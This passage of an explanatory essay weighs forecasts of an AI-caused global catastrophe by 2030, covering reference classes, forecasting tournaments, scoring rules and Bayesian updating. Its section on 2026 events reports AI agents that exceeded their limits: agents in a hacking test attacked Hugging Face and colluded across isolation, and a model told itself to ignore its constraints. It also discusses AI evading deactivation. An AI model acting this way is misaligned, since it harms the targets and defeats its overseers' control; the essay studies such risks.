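Forecasters often start with a reference class, a group of past cases similar to the one they are forecasting. No reference class contains an AI catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a record with no events. After n years without an event, it gives a chance of m / (n + m + 1) that at least one will happen in the next m years.

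The table applies the rule to the roughly 4.2 years between October 2026 and the end of 2030.

| Reference class | Record | Implied chance by the end of 2030 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | About 300,000 years without extinction | 0.0014% (extinction) | For nearly all of that time, people had no technology that could cause it |
| Disasters of any kind in recorded history | About 5,000 years, probably without a global catastrophe | 0.08% | Most of the record predates modern weapons, travel and computing |
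| Nuclear weapons | 81 years without a global catastrophe | 5% | A single technology with a short record |
| Species that met a more intelligent one | Many large mammals died out after humans arrived | None by 2030; high in the long run if AI surpasses people | The losses took centuries or longer, and the mammals did not design the humans |

The second and third rows differ about sixtyfold only because their records differ in length, since neither class contains a global catastrophe. With only 81 years of data, the estimate depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption that every possible yearly risk is equally likely. The 5% is therefore weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war and even weaker evidence about the risk from AI.

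The two groups in the 2023 project favoured different classes. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large mammals. When the organisers asked for the sceptics' best arguments, one worried participant noted that long theoretical arguments, as a class, are often wrong. Another, arguing for the worried side, said that because the classes give different answers, nobody should be extremely confident in a starting point.

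Another possible starting point for the estimate is the record of past doom prophecies. Every prediction of the end of the world whose date has passed has been wrong, which is a fair reason to be suspicious of new ones. But nobody would have survived to record a correct one, and most of the prophecies did not concern a machine that people were actually building.

### What a near date adds

For a catastrophe to count in a forecast for 2030, dangerous AI capabilities have to arrive early enough for the harm to unfold before the deadline.

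In the four-step example, the chance of capable systems by the end of 2030 was 25%. Suppose it takes two years to get from such a system to mass death, because someone has to build laboratories, factories or weapons, or the system first has to gain influence. Then only systems that arrive before 2029 count toward the estimate. If the 25% is spread evenly over the period, about 13% falls before 2029, and the estimate drops from 0.57% to 0.30%. If only 5% falls before 2029, the estimate drops to 0.11%.

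Much of the disagreement between worried and sceptical forecasters is about how long this delay will be. In the 2023 project, both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

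Automated AI research could shorten the delay. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described the possibility that AI systems doing AI research could compress progress into months, but added that experts disagree about how dramatic the effect would be. Faster research would not by itself make vaccines, factories or weapons quicker to produce, so it would shorten the first part of the delay more than the second.

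The delay matters less for misuse. Someone who wants to start an epidemic with AI's help might need only slightly better tools than today's, and an infectious disease can spread around the world within months.

### The case for a very low figure and the case for several percent

Much of the argument for a very low figure concerns physical obstacles. In September 2026, after Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%, CNN interviewed several experts. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, said that making a pathogen requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one misplaced piece can ruin it. He added that instructions for chemical weapons are already online, but laws, police and controls on supplies keep attacks rare. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public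 internet. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, had to enter on a USB drive.

The short time frame strengthens this case. The median expert does not expect general intelligence until about 2050, killing more than 800 million people would probably take a while, and smaller disasters along the way could prompt governments to act. Someone persuaded by these arguments might give a 10% chance that capable systems arrive early enough, a 20% chance that they or their users then attempt mass killing and get past the safeguards, and a 2% chance that such an attempt kills that many people. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.04%.

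Those who give several percent reply that these obstacles have only ever had to stop people. Nate Soares told CNN that a self-improving AI would not need to take anyone's nuclear weapons, because it could develop its own or something more advanced. Even without hating people, an AI that did not care about them could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of running more computers. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, suggested that a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. A forecaster who finds this plausible might give 40%, 40% and 25% for the same three steps, which multiply to 4%.

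These two estimates differ a hundredfold. The first step accounts for a factor of four, the second for a factor of two and the last for a factor of 12.5. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an attempt would succeed on such a scale, and less about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

Both sides' arguments about that last step have gaps. Stuxnet shows that a worm can get into an isolated facility if a person carries it in, and Larsen expects AI to be good at persuading people. But Soares's argument relies on a system that improves itself far beyond human ability, which would have to happen very soon to matter by 2030. He also doesn't specify what methods the system would use, and Khlaaf objects that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. The low case seems stronger for a deadline as close as 2030, but its best points are about delay, so it gets weaker as the deadline moves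 later.

### What a year without catastrophe changes

A forecast with a fixed end date should change as time passes, even if nothing is learned about AI. Let P be the original probability and p the part of it that the forecaster assigned to the time that has now gone by. If no catastrophe has happened, the probability for the time that remains is

(P − p) / (1 − p)

How quickly the estimate falls depends on when the forecaster expected the danger. Both columns below start with a 1% chance of a global catastrophe between 2027 and 2030. One forecaster spreads that 1% evenly, at 0.25% a year. The other assigns 0.01% to 2027, 0.04% to 2028, 0.15% to 2029 and 0.80% to 2030.

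| Date, with no catastrophe so far | Risk is even | Risk comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Start of 2028 | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| Start of 2029 | 0.50% | 0.95% |
| Start of 2030 | 0.25% | 0.80% |

Since the danger from AI probably depends on systems that nobody has built yet, the second column is the better guide. A forecaster who still gives almost 1% after two quiet years may be reasonable. A forecast for "the next ten years" need not fall at all, because its end date moves forward every year.

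Years without a catastrophe also do little to show whose view is right. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe in 2027 at 2.5%, an optimist puts it at 0.025%, and someone thinks they are equally likely to be right. The pessimist gives a 97.5% chance that 2027 will pass without a catastrophe, and the optimist gives 99.975%. If it does, the pessimist's chance of being right falls only from 50% to 49.4%. To learn more than that before 2030, forecasters need other events that the pessimist and the optimist predict differently.

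### What would change forecasters' minds?

The 2023 project was meant to find such events. The organisers wanted questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates of the risk by 2100. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had suggested many of the worried participants.

The two sides argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for useful questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The search produced about 250 ideas for questions. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and detailed forecasts on four.

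For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and what their estimate of the long-term risk would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's estimate of that risk would have to be if the event did not happen. The table gives some of the medians, with the sceptics' first and the worried group's second.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk by 2100 if it does | Risk by 2100 if it does not |
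|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild | 1%; 25% | 1%; 25% | 0.10%; 22.8% |
| Top superforecasters see a more than 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20%; 40% | 0.75%; 25% | 0.19%; 25% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2%; 11.5% | 0.20%; 40% | 0.12%; 18.9% |
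| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to making AI safe | 5%; 5% | 0.10%; 2% | 0.10%; 23.8% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10%; 25% | 0.10%; 25% | 0.10%; 25% |

The two groups would respond to different evidence. A theoretical solution would almost remove the worried group's concern but would not change the sceptics' estimate. The sceptics would respond to lethal technology and to demonstrations that AI can evade control. Fast economic growth, which is often taken as a sign of powerful AI, would not change the estimate of the median person in either group.

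For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The worried group would lower theirs to 6% if three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates.

The discussions did little to change the estimates. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups still did not overlap at the end, when the sceptics' highest estimate was 2% and the worried group's lowest was 2.4%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the response of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the gap well, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments. Disagreement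 about whether a few people would survive does not explain it well either. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100, the sceptics still gave a median of only 1%, against 32% for the worried group.

The organisers expected even the best question, the one about AI evading control, to close only about 5% of the gap, partly because the sceptics gave the event a 1% chance and so saw a 99% chance that their estimates would barely change. Someone whose estimate is now 0.1% cannot consistently think it more than 10% likely to rise above 1% later. If they did, their average future estimate would be above 0.1%, and they should raise their current one.

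The figures for individual events are rough. When given ten minutes to answer, the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 37% if AI causes two increasingly deadly events. In the version of the question that allowed an hour, they said 17%, which is lower than their estimate without any such events. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the sceptics do not represent superforecasters in general. They also did not ask how participants would react if several of the events happened together.

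Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary debated why the worried group relied more on long theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said that if a long argument fails to persuade people with good prediction records, that is strong evidence against it. This objection is reasonable, but the failure to persuade is weaker evidence here because the organisers had selected the unpersuaded group for its scepticism.

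In a related study, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three skilled forecasters about which plausible events would substantially change their estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. The measure combines how far an event would move a forecast with how likely the event is, so an event that would move a forecast a lot but is almost impossible scores low. A score of 100% would mean that the answer to a question is as informative as knowing whether extinction happens.

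The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, the researchers' were nine times as informative on average. The best question overall was whether AI causes large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffectual. It scored 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another strong question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country seriously restrict people's rights, for example by freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year.

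The exact ratios mean little because there were only eight judges, most of them already sceptical about AI risk. The study also measured what forecasters expect to change their minds, and they could be wrong about which events signal danger. Still, the platform questions scored low, which suggests that these forecasters would learn little about the risk of extinction from much of what people track about AI, such as general milestones in ability.

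### What do the events of 2026 change?

AI abilities have grown faster than many forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that benchmark results had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations by late 2025. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert expected the horizon for 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

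On the simplest reading, this evidence makes rapid progress more likely. If someone therefore raised their probability for the rapid scenario from 23% to 35%, their two-scenario estimate would rise from 0.29% to 0.40%.

Completing a three-hour software task is still far from matching the best humans at cognitive and physical work, which is one reason to be cautious about raising the estimate. Another is that the Mythos result was already public when the panel gave its risk forecasts, so raising the panel's figures because of it may count it twice. The sceptics of 2023 had also said in advance that ability alone would hardly change their estimates. Their median would be 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems and 0.10% if it did not.

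The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened in July, after the survey had closed, so the panel could not have taken it into account. OpenAI concluded in a technical report that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined in the attack. OpenAI disclosed further cases in September, according to the CNN report on Scripps News, including one in which an unreleased model had instructed itself to ignore its normal constraints.

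To update on such evidence using Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if one were not. Starting from the experts' 0.3%, a ratio of two gives about 0.6% and a ratio of five gives about 1.5%. If the incident was equally likely either way, the estimate stays at 0.3%.

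A high ratio is defensible because the break-in was the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics had said was missing. Large numbers of agents cooperated on something nobody had authorised, and the safeguards around them failed. OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public. A developer that takes so long to notice what its systems are doing may also be slow to stop something more harmful.

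One argument for a low ratio is that the agents' main goal, according to METR, seemed to be understanding how the test was scored, which is far from seizing power or killing anyone. The break-in also does not meet the 2023 project's strongest indicator, which requires evaluators to conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. It drew attention while the damage was still limited, and senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about it. Governments had already shown that they can act quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. If incidents like this lead to better controls, they could even lower the risk, as some worried participants thought the reaction to GPT-4 had done.

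In the four-step calculation, the break-in is evidence about the two middle steps, whether AI systems act against their makers' wishes and whether safeguards hold. A moderate increase in both probabilities seems reasonable. Doubling each would quadruple the experts' 0.3% to 1.2%, which is probably too large an increase, since their estimate already allowed for some failures of this kind. The break-in is much weaker evidence about the last step, whether an AI system, or someone using one, could kill a tenth of humanity before 2031. Someone who started at 0.3% would need new evidence about that step to reach several percent.

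## Can probabilities this small be trusted?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on the probability of AI extinction, because no forecaster can justify such a number to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can defend a probability by counting past cases, calculating from a tested theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement, but they think all three methods fail for AI.

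### The case against the numbers

Past cases are a good guide to the next one only if their causes are similar. Car insurers have such cases, and choosing a different set of past drivers might change their estimate of accident risk by only 20%. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps answer the main questions, which are whether people can build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

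In some fields, theory can make up for the lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed a very large asteroid hitting Earth, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from those. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on rare disasters, adds that astronomers who start with different estimates for an asteroid will reach the same one after enough observations of it. People who disagree about AI start from different ideas of what kind of problem it is, and no measurement has yet led them to agree.

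That leaves judgement, and judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

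Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. They say little about the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, which they find less persuasive. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, since a government that limits freedom owes the public an explanation. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as research, or to policy that relies on forecasts of nearer and clearer milestones.

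In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) made the same criticism of Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". She also quoted a survey of thousands of AI researchers whose write-up reports signs that such experts are not accurate forecasters. At one point she gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which is about six years too early.

### What happens without a number

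These are good reasons not to treat 1% as a measurement, but weaker reasons for doing without probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* before its last flight had no large statistical trials either. NASA still had to choose, and doing nothing in such cases is also a choice.

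The same applies to a government that leaves AI development alone because the risk is unknown. It is acting as if the risk were too small to justify intervening, which is a judgement about probability even if no official has written it down for others to criticise.

The critique also applies to arguments against restricting AI, as Aryeh Englander noted in a reader comment on AI Snake Oil, where the essay appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about how likely extinction is under two policies. If the evidence is too poor to support an estimate of 1%, it is hard to see how it could support this comparison. Their better recommendation is to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks. Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. He writes that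 expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but that analysts have tools other than probabilities for expressing uncertainty.

Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, argued that even with a reliable probability, a government would still need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, forecasters can estimate the chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such natural starting point, because companies work on controlling their systems anyway to sell them.

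Comparing a forecast with a policy to one without it does not necessarily show the policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths if a government mandates them, because governments are more likely to do so when an epidemic is bad. Forecasts of AI catastrophe "if strict laws pass" could mislead in the same way, since frightening incidents would make strict laws more likely. The paper proposes asking forecasters what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same.

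### Why scores barely register rare events

Forecasters could still earn trust through good records on other questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

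If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from luck, which even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. It is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

For ordinary events, the squared-error penalty is noticeable. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 70% gives a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01. Forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% gives a penalty of 0.009², or about 0.00008. The second forecast understates the risk tenfold, yet its penalty is less than a hundredth of the first.

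Counting how many predicted events happen also does little to distinguish one small probability from another. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance. If that is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). If the true chance is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that none happens. That outcome is only about two and a half times as likely under the lower figure, so it is weak evidence for it.

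If the true probability of an event is 1% and it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% gets a better Brier score than one who correctly said 1%. The accurate forecaster needs roughly 1,500 such questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead. The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI disasters are not, because a single breakthrough or failure could settle many of them at once.

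Narayanan and Kapoor describe a more extreme case. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same, except that they never go below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts using the Brier score. It would take about a hundred million using the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened.

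Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. No person could answer that many carefully, so the conclusion still holds. But a test made up only of rare events would need far fewer questions, and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute suggested one in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Researchers know roughly how often lightning or a falling fridge kills someone, so they can compare people's estimates with the real rates.

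The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this encourages an unsure forecaster to answer near the top of the range they consider plausible. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Their best answer under either scoring rule is the average, 0.505%, which is about fifty times the lower figure and about half the higher one. This is less of a distortion than it seems, because 0.505% is the probability that person should give.

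### What superforecasters' records show

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, many about politics and economics. There is much less evidence about probabilities of a few percent or less. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute staff member, writing in a personal capacity, called the forecasting of low probabilities "very little studied". Karger agreed in 2024 that researchers did not yet know how best to ask forecasters for such low probabilities. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was running an experiment in which some ways of asking seemed to give more accurate answers than others, but it had only a few hundred participants at the time.

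The first results from the 2022 tournament cover a slightly longer range. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

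This weakens one argument for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's forecasts deserve weight, the superforecasters' should, because trained generalists have outperformed specialists in past research. The superforecasters did not outperform the specialists on these questions. Their mistake about AI progress also matters, since they gave low estimates of extinction risk partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive late. Even so, 38 questions cannot show whether the risk by 2030 is closer to 0.01% or 1%.

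Short-term accuracy may also reveal little about who is right in the long run, because people who disagree about the danger often make similar short-term forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line.

More evidence will come in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes plans to check whether people who forecast well over one or two years also do well over five to eight, and whether they hold different views on extinction. One of the forecasts to be checked is the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, which both groups predicted would be about two.

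AI models have an even shorter record. ForecastBench, a test of their forecasting ability, now uses a rescaled Brier score on which always guessing even odds earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the nearest dates. A high score would therefore be weak evidence that the models' weekly estimates of catastrophe by 2030 or 2050 are accurate.

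### Only survivors collect

Extinction questions also have an incentive problem. Suppose an organiser promises to pay forecasters according to their Brier scores in 2031, and one of them believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by then. If people survive, answering 10% instead of zero makes that forecaster's score worse by 0.01, which reduces their pay. If everyone dies, nobody gets paid. The forecaster therefore earns the most by answering zero, whatever they believe.

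Betting has the same flaw. A share that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its buyer, so anyone who sells one and holds that position to the end makes a profit. A price of 5% or 13% on such a market must have some other explanation, such as traders hoping to resell early or make a point.

A loan can get around part of this problem. A pessimist could borrow $100 now and repay a larger sum at the end of 2030 if people are still alive. Ignoring interest, someone who believes the chance of extinction is 1% would break even by repaying $101.01, and someone who believes it is 0.1% would break even at $100.10. Even a small disagreement about interest rates could outweigh that 91-cent difference, so the loan could reveal a belief in a 50% chance of extinction but not distinguish between two small probabilities.

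The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its most distant questions. In this method, organisers put forecasters in two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast, so they can pay the prizes as soon as both groups have answered. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

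People who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on an answer other than the most careful one. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever answer they share, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. 500 million becomes the only stable answer if everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do the serious modelling, and if they all expect such modelling to lead to the same result.

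In one of two studies, people were randomly assigned to different scoring methods. Those with reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people who weren't rewarded for accuracy. In the other study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that the resulting ranking of the policies held up well in hindsight. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method works for an event that may have a chance of one in a thousand.

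A forecaster with unusual knowledge has a reason to leave it out of their forecast. For example, someone who has read an important article in a language few others know would score worse for using it if the other group had missed it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This answer works less well for AI risk, where people have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how convincing they are. Someone with a correct but unpopular view would still score better by predicting the popular one.

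Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth when there is so little evidence. They also note that the tournament's medians are now public. Future entrants can start from them and adjust slightly, so the range of estimates might narrow even if nobody has learned more about the risk.

The tournament participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction for every source of risk. That could mean that better forecasters see less danger. But people often assume that others think as they do, so those with typical views find others easier to predict. Participants with very high estimates would then do badly at reciprocal scoring even if they were right about the risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to extend the method to the quality of questions and explanations,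 which might reward a good argument for an unpopular estimate.

### Percentages, odds and round numbers

How a question is asked can change the answer far more than debate does. The tournament's organisers also surveyed several hundred college graduates from the general public, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams. When asked for percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

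The organisers then showed the same people eight to ten events with known probabilities, such as a person's lifetime chance of dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and asked them again, this time for odds.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds, with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

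It is unclear whether the new answers are better. They put the end of humanity this century at fifty times less likely than one person's death by lightning, and it is hard to see what could justify such confidence. When the organisers removed the least likely examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just mean that the risk is very low.

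The second survey used odds instead of percentages and also added examples of unlikely events, so it cannot show which change mattered. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the odds had lowered the answers, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and other remote chances, and percentages used for elections. Another thought the examples had lowered them. Giving some people odds without the unlikely examples, and others percentages with them, would separate the two effects. The people surveyed had also answered once before, so some may have taken the second question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

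Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed. The institute's staff member argued that most of the experts had already thought their views through and that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that if odds and examples lowered the superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, the effect would be far weaker than it was for the public but would still completely change their estimates of risk. When Karger gave his interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

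The effect is a form of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The tournament's background material on AI also showed its experts seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 ended up at 3%. This does not prove that the list influenced them, since they may have already known the estimates or reached similar ones independently.

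People also prefer round numbers. The 2026 expert panel's three medians for a world of rapid AI progress were exactly 1%, 5% and 10%, and the panel's beliefs are unlikely to be that tidy. Rounding 48% to 50% hardly matters, but a forecaster who thinks in whole percentages has to round 0.2% either up to 1%, which multiplies the risk by five, or down to zero, which removes it. A median as low as 1% is best read as something like "between a few in a thousand and a few in a hundred".

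### When the argument itself may be wrong

The doubts so far have been about people's judgement, but calculated risks have a different problem. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) set it out shortly before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began to operate. Some people feared that the collider could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the danger was negligible. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by at least forty zeros.

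No one can be that sure of an argument. When a report concludes that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, that is the probability if the report's reasoning is correct. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The second half of the formula covers the possibility that the argument is unsound and the disaster happens anyway.

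Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound, and in that case the chance of disaster is 0.1%. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a mistake. Making the report's own calculation more precise would hardly change the total, while a second, independent argument for safety could reduce it a great deal.

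A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can be in the background theory, the model of the particular case, or the arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was fifteen.

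A flawed safety argument does not imply a large risk. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, put the risk of one type of disaster below two in a billion a year. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. Five years after the machine started, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that this fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe a planet that such collisions had destroyed. When they corrected the argument, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion a year.

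The formula can raise or lower an estimate, as the next table shows. For illustration, the table uses a 10% chance that an argument about AI is unsound and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is.

| Risk according to the argument | Risk after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 0.3% | 0.37% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

The one-in-a-million figure rises a thousandfold and 0.01% rises elevenfold, while 0.3% rises by only about a quarter, 1% stays the same and 10% falls. But nearly all of the 0.10% in the first row comes from multiplying the two assumed numbers, 10% and 1%. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails at 0.001% instead of 1% would get about two in a million. The formula shows that an argument cannot justify extreme confidence unless it is extremely reliable, but only evidence about AI can show whether the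 risk is high if the argument fails.

Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answered that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. AI is different because people have described mechanisms, however uncertain, and the incidents of 2026 show that some of the early steps in those mechanisms can happen.

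The formula does not apply directly to every low forecast. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a one-in-a-million chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030, but this was an overall judgement, not a calculation. If they had already allowed for being wrong about AI, adding another allowance would count the same doubt twice. Still, to give a figure that low, they had to be almost certain that no unexpected route to extinction would appear in eight years, and that certainty is hard to defend because they underestimated AI progress. The 2026 experts' 0.3% for a global catastrophe does not depend on such extreme confidence, so the chance of a hidden flaw is a much weaker reason to revise it. The 0.3% figure could still easily be several times too high or too low for the other reasons given above.

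## How does the risk compare with an asteroid on a possible collision course?

In February 2025, NASA gave an asteroid a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That is about ten times the 0.3% chance that the 2026 expert panel gave an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030, although the asteroid could have destroyed at most a city. Space agencies already had rules for such a warning, so the case is a good example of how institutions respond to a small chance of disaster when they trust the estimate.

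### The case of asteroid 2024 YR4

A survey telescope in Chile found the asteroid on December 27, 2024, two days after it passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Three centres calculate impact risks, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one in Italy. All three soon found a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032, according to Borzych's *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), a review for NASA of the response.

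The table gives NASA's estimates, which come from Borzych's review and from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*.

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
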